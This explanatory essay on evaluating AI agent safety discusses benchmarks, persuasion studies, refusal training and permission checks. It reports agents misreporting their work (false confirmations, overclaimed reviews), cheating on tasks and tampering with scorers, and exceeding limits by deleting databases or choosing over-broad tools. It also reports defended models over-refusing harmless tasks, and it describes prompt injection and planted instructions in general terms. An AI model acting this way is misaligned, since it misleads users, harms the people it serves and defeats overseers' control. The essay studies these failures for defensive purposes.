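An AI label can help stop a harmful command only if the receiving program has a rule about such labels. Without one, a database deletes the same records whoever wrote the instruction. A website could limit how many requests it accepts from agents that identify themselves, and a software project could automatically reject code labeled as AI-written. These rules require labels that are hard to fake or remove, but they don't depend on anyone being persuaded by the label.

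## Whether safety tests built for actions measure harm from statements

Monitors and labels deal with agents already in use, but companies can also test an agent before they rely on it. Many available tests score what the agent does to a computer system, and some newer ones also score what it writes. Measuring how the writing affects a reader is much harder.

### How action tests score an agent

In a typical action test, researchers put an agent in a simulated system, such as a copy of a shop's database, give it a task and record what it does. They can score the final state of the system or the calls the agent attempted. Suppose a shop tells its agent to refund one order and the agent tries to refund two. If both refunds go through, comparing the final database with the correct one reveals the extra refund. If the payment program blocks the extra refund, the two databases match, and only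 the list of calls shows the attempt.

Building a simulated system takes a lot of work, so ToolEmu, an early test that Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to imitate the tools. Another model judges whether the agent's actions were risky. AgentHarm, from 2024, tests whether agents will carry out 110 openly malicious tasks, in categories such as fraud and harassment.

A test that checks only the final state of the database can't detect a false statement to a customer. If the agent tells a customer that it has refunded an order when it hasn't, the database is the same as if the agent had sent no message. If the shop's rules forbid the refund, an unchanged database is the correct result, so the agent passes the test.

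### A simulated company that blocks every change

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) scored agents' statements as well as their actions. Era by Eon is a commercial product that simulates a company's business software and fills it with invented employees, customers and records, so the benchmark also publicizes the product. The agents could use ten simulated systems, including Salesforce for customer records, Zendesk for support tickets and Slack for chat.

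A program called a gateway sat between the agent and these systems. It let the agent read everything but blocked every change and recorded each attempt. In most tasks it reported that nothing had changed, and in a few it responded as if the change had worked. Messages to customers counted as changes, so the gateway blocked those too, but the graders scored them as if the agent had sent them.

In October 2026, Sadon and colleagues ran 19 models three times on each of 41 tasks. Of the 2,337 runs, 2,304 produced an answer, and 918 of those (40 percent) contained at least one violation. The table shows the six classes of violation, with each run counted once.

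| Class | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | 290 | Telling a clinic that a patient's allergy record is up to date after the system refused the update |
| Followed plant | 266 | Reporting a solved support ticket as open because of false messages that the researchers planted in Slack |
| Sensitive data to the wrong audience | 249 | Giving a customer the company's confidential estimate of how likely that customer is to leave |
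| Unsupported promise | 93 | Giving a delivery date that no record contains |
| Action against policy | 13 | Trying to purge records that the company must keep |
| Refused safe twin | 7 | Refusing a proper request |

Code flagged runs that matched a pattern of misconduct written for each task. A person then read every flagged run and made the final decision, but most flagged runs had only one reader. Nobody seems to have read the unflagged runs, so the researchers may have missed kinds of false statement they hadn't anticipated.

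An agent could avoid most violations by refusing to do anything. To catch this, Sadon and colleagues gave several tasks a "safe twin", which looks the same as the original but contains a request the agent should carry out. In one original task, a customer claims in a ticket comment that the company has approved a 20 percent credit, but the staff's record lists the customer as ineligible. The agent should report that there is no approved credit. In the safe twin, the staff's record confirms the credit, so the agent should report it. An agent can't pass both tasks by accepting every comment as true or by refusing to discuss credits.

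Agents refused a safe twin in only 7 runs, but they could also avoid violations by doing the task badly. Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the four lowest violation rates, 23 percent, but it did the task correctly in only 30 of its 122 answered runs, the fewest of any model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a similar violation rate, 22 percent, and did the task correctly in 88 of 123 runs.

### How the choice of tasks shapes the totals

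False claims, disclosures and unsupported promises make up 632 of the 918 violations, and all three do harm mainly through a reader. Only 13 violations are actions against policy. Even so, the test can't establish that agents mislead people far more often than they take forbidden actions.

Almost all of the 13 forbidden actions were attempts at the same purge. The task involving that purge had only 57 runs, so agents attempted it in roughly a fifth of them. If more of the 41 tasks had put pressure on agents to delete things, agents would probably have attempted many more forbidden actions. By contrast, twelve of the tasks mostly placed a confidential figure or a misleading document next to the answer, which gave agents many chances to disclose the figure or believe the document.

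The gateway also creates opportunities for false claims. In ordinary work most changes succeed, so "I've updated the record" is usually true. Models gave the clinic a false confirmation in 10 of the 57 runs of the allergy task, or about 18 percent. If a real clinic's software refused one change in 100, models that behaved the same way would give a false confirmation for about one change in 570.

Even so, other evidence suggests that agents often misreport their work outside this setup. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to review a set of files and left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 percent of these incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026),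 which sorts users' accounts of failures, includes 679 cases in which an agent misreported what it had done, about 10 percent of the total. One user found that an agent had never updated one of 15 files it had reported as finished.

### Messages that no customer read

The Era benchmark shows that a sandboxed test can catch false statements. The gateway held back the agents' messages as well as their changes, so only graders who already knew the right answers read the messages.

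The correct answer to each task was known because code had generated it along with the whole company. This method can check statements about a company's own records, such as whether a ticket is open. It wouldn't help with an agent's claim that a real caterer failed a hygiene inspection, because no one can generate the answer to that in advance.

No real customer read the messages, so the benchmark can't show whether anyone would have believed them or what that person would have lost. In the notation H(a, b), it shows that an agent wrote something that could change b, but it doesn't measure the change in b or the resulting harm. The benchmark counts a false claim about a patient's allergy the same as a false claim that someone has escalated a complaint.

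An agent can send a change and a message announcing it at the same time, before it learns that the gateway has refused the change. Under one of their grading rules, Sadon and colleagues don't count such a message as a false claim, because the model couldn't have known about the refusal. This is a fair way to judge the model, but a clinic that received the message would be just as wrong about the patient's allergy as if the agent had known it was false.

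### Scoring a post without its readers

Some tests score agents on whether they spread harmful text. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, gave agents 300 tasks on a simulated desktop computer, each with an instruction that sounded harmless. Thirteen tasks involved misinformation and 12 involved harassment. In one, a teacher asks the agent to copy feedback from a text file into a student's essay, but the file contains insults.

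The agent fails this task if it inserts the insults in any of three attempts. For all but the pop-up tasks, a language model read the record of each attempt and judged whether the agent had done what the task's rule described. Most of the openly available models failed every harassment and misinformation task. Claude 4.5 Opus, which is now about a year old, failed 8 of the 12 harassment tasks and 3 of the 13 misinformation tasks. In some harassment tasks, it repeated the abuse word for word before forwarding it, seemingly treating delivering a message as different from writing one.

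This is still an action test, because the rule concerns whether the text ended up in the document. That makes it easy to score reliably, but no student reads the comment. A test like this would also give a false post about a caterer the same mark whether it seemed to come from an anonymous account or from the health department, although the second would lose him far more business.

### Measuring what people believe

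Researchers can measure a change in belief by asking people what they think before and after they read something. This takes more time and money than checking a database, but it provides evidence that transcripts alone can't, including those in *Who's in Charge?*

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed the proposal by text with an AI or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

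The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had weeks to prepare. They shifted opinion 8.3 points more than the unrelated chat did, and the AI models shifted it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

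The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell them apart, since the share of a partner's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the partner had lied. So the number of false statements in a transcript, which is the sort of thing the Era benchmark counts, is a poor guide to how far the reader's opinion moved.

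Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Those participants had been paid to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people who are using it for other things. They built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they gave some participants' chatbots a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The instruction told the chatbot to argue briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally.

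After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinion by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved opinion by 0.49 points. If the question were a ballot measure, the hidden arguments would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the single conversation by 21. The 1-point change is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although the 0.05-point shift on the full scale was just detectable.

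Eight weeks of ordinary use of the chatbot shifted opinion on the policy by 0.034 standard deviations, much less than one would predict from the persuasiveness of its models' writing alone. In a separate trial, the two models behind the chatbot shifted opinion on the same policy by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in one conversation devoted to it.

Much of the gap exists because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Mentions were this rare even though the researchers added two features partway through to encourage conversations about economics.

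But the rarity of hidden arguments doesn't fully explain their small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated that even among people who received one, the effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their opinions moved no further. A monitor that counted persuasive passages would have ranked these people as the most influenced.

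The experiment varied the texts as well as the setting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of setting. The passages on basic income totaled a median of 54 words per hidden-persuasion conversation, compared with 212 per open one. The longer argument may explain some of the difference in effect.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, provides more direct evidence about the text. In the study, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India took part in tests on public policy, investments or health supplements. About a third read information cards, and the rest discussed the subject with a model that had a hidden goal. For about half of those who talked to the model, the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. On public policy, this instruction raised the share of replies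 with such a technique from 8.8 to 30.3 percent but made no significant difference to how many people changed their minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. On investments and health, the instruction made some of the measured effects larger.

Testers seem unable to determine a message's effect on readers from its text alone. A test that counted manipulative phrases would have rated one version of the public policy chatbot more than three times as bad as the other, even though the two had similar effects on people's beliefs.

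None of these three studies measured much actual harm. Someone who comes to support basic income hasn't necessarily lost anything, and the investments and supplements in the DeepMind study were invented. The small effect of hidden persuasion is also weak evidence about the effects of ordinary false statements. People often have reasons to resist a political argument, but a single sentence from a chatbot about bereavement fares misled Jake Moffatt, who had no reason to doubt it.

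### Simulated readers

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so many researchers have a language model play the reader. This can work well when the simulated person only has to keep a task going. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), a simulated user answers the agent's questions from a fixed description of what the user wants. The test also counts false claims to this user, such as reporting an order that the agent never placed. Counting them doesn't require knowing whether the user would believe them.

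Predicting belief is much harder. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a forum where people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. They showed the replies one at a time to eight models, which had to play the poster and decide whether their view had changed.

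The models were wrong between 41 and 46 percent of the time, while random guessing would be wrong about half the time. Some models yielded too often and others too rarely. Their answers also matched one another considerably more than they matched the humans' answers, so taking a vote among several models would probably repeat their shared mistakes.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports that the choice of simulated reader can also change which persuader looks best. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same 15 models, without human participants. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. For the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between rankings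 was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Human readers are better evidence, but testers need to measure their accuracy as well as their confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes user studies in which people looked for errors in records of an agent's work. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. If the researchers had measured only confidence, they would have concluded that the display protected people from mistakes.

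### Testing on people who have not agreed

Testers can let an agent delete a simulated database table without asking anyone's permission, and they can restore the table afterwards. A test of what people believe after reading an agent's output needs a human participant, and it may leave that person believing something false.

Participants in all three human experiments agreed to take part in research without knowing everything about it. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Velez and colleagues warned participants that they might see persuasive information but didn't reveal the chatbot's instruction. Akbulut and colleagues invented charities and investment funds, then explained the deception in a video afterwards and used a quiz to check that participants had understood.

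Corrections in Thorson's experiments left some of the effect behind, and explaining a deception afterwards is a form of correction, so it may do the same. A test that showed people a false accusation against a real caterer could therefore lose him business, even if every reader had agreed to take part. Researchers can avoid this by inventing a caterer, though readers may react differently to someone they could never have met.

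Ethical limits also make the results less realistic. Akbulut and colleagues measured small stand-ins for harm, such as giving up part of a bonus, because, they write, researchers can't justify causing participants real harm. Requiring consent also changes who takes part. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million voters and got 3,160 participants, or about one in 1,570. These people knew they were in a study, which may have made them more guarded than ordinary users.

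Some people have in effect tested readers without asking them. Neither the charities that received false claims from the AI Village agents nor Rob Pike had volunteered. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh called it a kind of social experiment. Such cases are more realistic than a study with volunteers, but they are a poor substitute for one because they have no comparison group and nobody measured what the readers believed beforehand.

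### Misreading the results of a test

The published result of a safety test is also a statement that people rely on, and it can mislead them even if every number is right. The Era benchmark uses tasks designed around situations in which agents might go wrong, and these situations are far less common in ordinary office work. A news report could mislead readers by turning the benchmark's 40 percent figure into a claim that AI agents break the rules in 40 percent of their work.

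A model's violation rate can also depend on decisions that few readers will notice. After seeing their initial results, Sadon and colleagues used new rules to settle some unclear cases, which raised Claude Opus 5.5's rate from 17 to 22 percent. They also excluded all three of its runs on the purge task because it refused to start. Counting those runs as violations would have raised its rate to 24 percent. With so few runs, the differences among the four best models are too small to rank them, although a newspaper might still report one as the best.

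Refusals cause a different problem in tests of persuasion. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refusals as zero, so a model that declines to manipulate anyone looks like one that is bad at it. A company that read the low score as a lack of ability might decide it didn't need safeguards, even though the model could be very persuasive if someone got around the refusals.

The two main results from Velez and colleagues can also mislead when cited separately. The claim that AI moves votes by 21 points omits that people were paid to have the conversation and that their opinions were measured straight afterwards. The researchers note that an effect the size of the other result, 1 point, could matter in a close election, though it may sound harmless on its own.

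Outsiders can't always check the details. Sadon and colleagues kept their task requests and planted messages secret, since others could reuse the wording to attack agents. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example transcripts, partly because the rest could help someone train a more persuasive model. These are good reasons, but readers must take more on trust, including whether the tasks were fair.

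Suppose a shop chooses Nova Pro as its customer service agent because it is in the top group for violation rate and was cheap to run. In the benchmark, that model did about a quarter of its tasks correctly. The paper prints the number of correct runs in the same table as the violation rate, but a buyer who saw only the ranking would miss it.

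## Whether refusal training and content filters prevent harmful actions

A shop that chooses an agent by its test scores also relies on how the developer trained it. Developers first used many of the training methods on chatbots, mainly to stop them from writing harmful text, such as instructions for making a weapon. The usual methods were refusal training and content filters, and developers now apply versions of both to agents.

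### How the two methods work

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. In a common version, each training example contains a request and two replies, and the developers mark the one they prefer. If the request is for help with a bomb, they prefer the refusal. Training then changes the model to reduce this quantity:

−ln σ(β × [ln(p(w)/p₀(w)) − ln(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here p(w) is the probability that the model writes the preferred reply, p(l) is the probability that it writes the other, and p₀ gives the same probabilities before training. The function σ(z) is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β controls how far training can move the model from its starting point. With β at 0.1, the quantity starts at 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful reply, the quantity falls to 0.63. The calculation uses only the text of the request and the two replies.

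A content filter is a separate program that reads requests, replies or both, and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. Refusal training and content filters are both suited to withholding weapon instructions because these are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, so the developer doesn't need to know who is asking.

Refusal training and content filters are fairly good at preventing harmful actions. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in safety tests, publishes results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including those of attempts to trick models into helping with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeded 1.4 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Persistent attackers have better odds. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times against GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least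 once.

### The argument that they can't make actions safe

Li and Zhao argue that using these methods to control an agent's actions is a mistake about where the harm lies. Their argument has four steps:

1. Whether content is harmful depends only on the output, so a model or filter can learn to recognise it.
2. An action is harmful when it uses more authority than the user granted, or when it follows an instruction from an untrusted source.
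3. The text that the model sees contains neither the grant nor reliable information about where an instruction came from.
4. Training a model on text therefore can't make its actions safe.

For example, a command to delete a customer's account looks the same whether the customer asked for it or a stranger did.

In place of a refusal score, they propose three conditions for an action a. Each equals 1 if the action meets it and 0 otherwise:

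- Competence, C(a): the action accomplishes what the user intended.
- Restraint, R(a): auth(a) ⊆ A, which means that the authority the action uses, auth(a), lies within the grant, A.
- Resistance, B(a): ¬adv(a), which means that the action doesn't obey a malicious request or a planted instruction.

An action is safe in their sense if and only if it meets all three conditions, written C(a) ∧ R(a) ∧ B(a) = 1. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to refund a 30-dollar order, and the agent is permitted to issue refunds of up to 50 dollars through the ordinary refund tool.

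| What the agent does | C | R | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the order with the refund tool | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Refuses | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Refunds the order with an administrator's account | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refunds the order, plus 40 dollars to a stranger whose note asked for it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A test that records only whether the agent refused a harmless request scores the first and third rows the same. The customer gets the right refund in both, but in the third row the agent uses an account that can refund every order in the shop.

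### Defended models that fail at the first step

Li and Zhao draw their evidence from three earlier studies that they also worked on. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examined models that developers had trained to reject planted instructions. In many of the training sets, the attacks shared superficial features, such as certain words or a position late in the text. A model can score well in training by learning those features, and then reject harmless text that has them. Li and Zhao report that defended models rejected harmless reasoning up to 90 percent of the time when it came late in the text.

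The second study, *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026), tested small models with and without such training on 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign are three versions of the training.

| Model | Defence | Failed at first step | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% |
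| Llama 3.1 | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral | None | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% |

Defended models reportedly fail at the first step on 47 to 77 percent of harmless tasks, compared with 3 percent for the base model. The agents hadn't yet read any outside text, so a suspicious document can't have caused these failures. In one case, a model with access to file tools replied that it couldn't work with files.

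But the range leaves out Meta SecAlign, which barely reduced the number of completed tasks. A bad first step also doesn't always ruin the task, because the agent can try again. Llama 3 with StruQ failed at the first step more often than any other model in the table, yet it completed nearly as many tasks as the undefended version. Most of StruQ's failures were badly formed commands, not refusals, which suggests that StruQ damaged the model's ability to use tools rather than making it too cautious.

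The later paper also found that SecAlign training roughly doubled Mistral's timeout rate, from about half of the tasks to 99 percent. The paper says defence training raised timeouts from 13 percent to as high as 99 percent, but the 13 percent is for undefended Llama 3.

The researchers also claim that the training made models easier to attack. On 289 attacks written to avoid obvious warning signs, undefended Llama 3 refused 82.7 percent, compared with 37.4 percent after StruQ and 26.7 percent after SecAlign. Mistral's refusal rate rose from 12.8 to 18.0 percent after StruQ but fell to 6.6 percent after SecAlign. The researchers built this attack set partly around cases where the undefended model refuses and the defended one complies, so refusals would probably fall less on ordinary attacks.

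"Undefended" is also slightly misleading. Llama 3's developers had already trained it on human feedback, which may be why it refused so many attacks. When one request described deleting a user's account as a product test, the original model declined because it couldn't confirm that anyone had authorised it, while the StruQ version deleted the account. Defence training did harm in this case, but the original model had learned from text to ask about authorisation.

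### Agents that reach for the broader tool

The third study, *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten leading models that had no special defence training. In one test, the models chose a "skill", a set of instructions for one kind of work, from a list of 20. In a separate test, they received a skill and chose tools to carry out a request. A model that only had to count unread emails could pick a skill limited to folder names and counts, or one that could reorganise the whole mailbox. The broad options were easier to use because they usually needed fewer details, such as the name of a folder.

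Li and colleagues calculated, rather than directly observed, that agents used the least privilege necessary in under 15 percent of requests. They multiplied how often each agent chose exactly the right skill by how often it chose exactly the right tools. For Claude Opus 4.7, these rates were 54.8 percent and 26.1 percent, which gives 14.3 percent, the best result of the ten.

Choices that were too narrow also count as misses in that figure. The model gave an answer without excess privilege in 64.5 and 52.6 percent of cases, and the product of those shares is 34 percent. The scoring was also strict, because any tool missing from the answer key, even a weak one, counted as too much privilege. On the online shopping requests, no model chose exactly the right tools more than 2.2 percent of the time. On email alone, Claude Opus 4.7 would score 31 percent instead of 14.

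Even 34 percent is a poor result for an agent with access to someone's mailbox. The figure also depends heavily on how people phrase their requests. Models chose too broad a skill or none at all in 3 to 17 percent of cases when the request almost stated the authority needed, and in 75 to 87 percent when the wording hinted at a wider job than the user needed.

### Permission checks outside the model

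Li and Zhao would replace refusal with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. The idea is much older than language models, and they trace it to a 1975 paper by the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. A separate program holds the grant and enforces it:

1. The model proposes an action, such as a refund of 80 dollars.
2. The program compares the action with the grant and checks where the instruction came from.
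3. It then allows the action, narrows it or asks a human.

If the limit were 50 dollars, the program would send the 80-dollar refund to the owner. It compares two numbers, so clever wording can't change the result. Li and Zhao add that developers could then drop defence training and avoid the damage it does to agents. Such a check can also outlast changes to the model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that further training by someone else can remove a model's internal safeguards, while controls on the platform that runs it can remain.

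The check works only if every action has to pass through it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database avoided the usual protections by using an old interface. Somebody also has to write the grant, which is easy for refunds but much harder for a request like "sort out my inbox". Li and Zhao list this as an open problem, along with how a grant should pass from an agent to other agents it starts.

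Dropping all training against harmful actions would be a mistake, because a permission check does little against a malicious owner. If a fraudster tells his own agent to email fake invoices, the check allows it, because the instruction comes from him and he has given the agent permission to send email. A model trained to refuse fraud might not write the invoices. Li and Zhao accept refusal training for harmful content and could reply that a fake invoice falls under it, but then the same training is also preventing a harmful action. The fraudster can't bypass that training by giving the agent more permissions.

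### Text that is harmful only if it is false

The first step of the argument is too simple, because it counts defamation among the harms that Li and Zhao say lie in the output alone. An accusation that a caterer failed a hygiene inspection is defamation only if it is false, and the wording doesn't show whether it is. The same is true of false authority, since signing advice "Dr Lund, chief pharmacist" is false authority only if Dr Lund didn't write it.

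A filter trained on examples of defamation would probably learn what accusations usually look like. It might then block an angry but accurate complaint and pass a calm but invented one, much as the defended models reacted to suspicious words.

Li and Zhao could accept this and move defamation out of the first category without changing their case about actions. If anything, the example supports their broader point that training on text can't supply facts that the text lacks.

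Their remedy doesn't work for defamation, though. A program can store the grant because the owner decides what it contains, but no owner can decide whether a caterer passed an inspection. Leaked secrets, which Li and Zhao also place in the output, are easier to handle. For example, a company can safely email its estimate of how likely a customer is to leave to the sales manager, but not to the customer. The company can list who may see the estimate, and a program can check the recipient against that list.

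### Putting the grant in writing

According to the third step, the grant is missing from what the model reads, but an operator can write it there. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Minh Hoang (2026) told a version of OpenAI's Astra that a test would measure its own ability at chess, and it used a chess program in all 20 attempts. Minh Hoang then added a short file explaining that "your own ability" meant the model's own reasoning, and it used the program in none of 5 attempts. Five attempts is a small sample, and a model that used the program 45 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of never using it in five attempts. Still, the change from 20 out of 20 is hard to attribute to luck.

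The best reply comes from the second test in *FORTIS*. Each model received a document that stated plainly what the skill could and couldn't do, yet the models still overreached or did nothing in 45 to 67 percent of cases. Li and colleagues conclude that models treat written limits as advice. The strict answer key inflates these figures, and when the right tools were straightforward, failure rates ranged from 4.5 percent for Gemini 3 Flash to 50.9 percent for GPT-5.5. But when a request came close to the limit of the skill, every model failed at least 71 percent of the time.

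During Jason Lemkin's code freeze, the agent deleted his database despite his written warnings, which supports the same conclusion. Missing information can't explain that failure, so this part of Li and Zhao's diagnosis is wrong for his case. But the failure seems to strengthen the case for their remedy, because if an agent can exceed a limit it has read, the operator needs something else to enforce that limit.

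Developers can also mark the source of an instruction in the text. An agent's software can identify which text came from a tool and label all of it as untrusted without judging whether any of it is hostile. This answers Li and Zhao's objection that a developer would have to know which text is hostile before labelling it. Li and Zhao tried this labelling with Meta SecAlign in their 2026 experiments. About a quarter of the tasks included phrases that resembled attacks, and the model completed 89.7 percent of all tasks without refusing or warning about anything. They treat the absence of warnings as a failure of the defence, but by their own three conditions, an agent that ignores a planted phrase and finishes its work has acted correctly. The phrases only resembled attacks, so the test is weak evidence about how the model would handle a real one.

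### How much training changes what agents do

Leading models cheat at very different rates, which we might not expect if training on text couldn't make actions safer. Gray Swan measured how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

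These models differ in size, age and design as well as training, so the tracker can't isolate the cause of the nearly eightyfold difference, though training most likely explains much of it. The Llama and Mistral experiments are better controlled because the researchers compared the same model before and after defence training. That training changed the agents' actions a great deal, but mostly for the worse.

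Agents that behave well in one setting may also not do so in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing that a checker had accepted a teammate's cheat. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

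The type of task also matters. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Newer models aren't always better behaved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

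Training makes bad actions rarer but doesn't rule them out. Suppose a company's agents do 10,000 tasks a day where cheating is possible. At Gray Swan's rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat on about 80 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash on about 6,280. The company has good reason to prefer Astra, but 80 a day is still far too many if one could delete a production database. A permission check that blocks the deletion works equally well with either model.

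Permission checks have the opposite weakness, because they can't stop an agent from doing damage that its permissions allow. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and it didn't file a report. If the agent had permission to delete files from that area, a permission check would have approved the deletion. The operator could tighten the permissions to exclude files in use, but only if they anticipated the problem. For problems nobody anticipated, the other team depends on the agent checking before it deletes, which training can make more likely.
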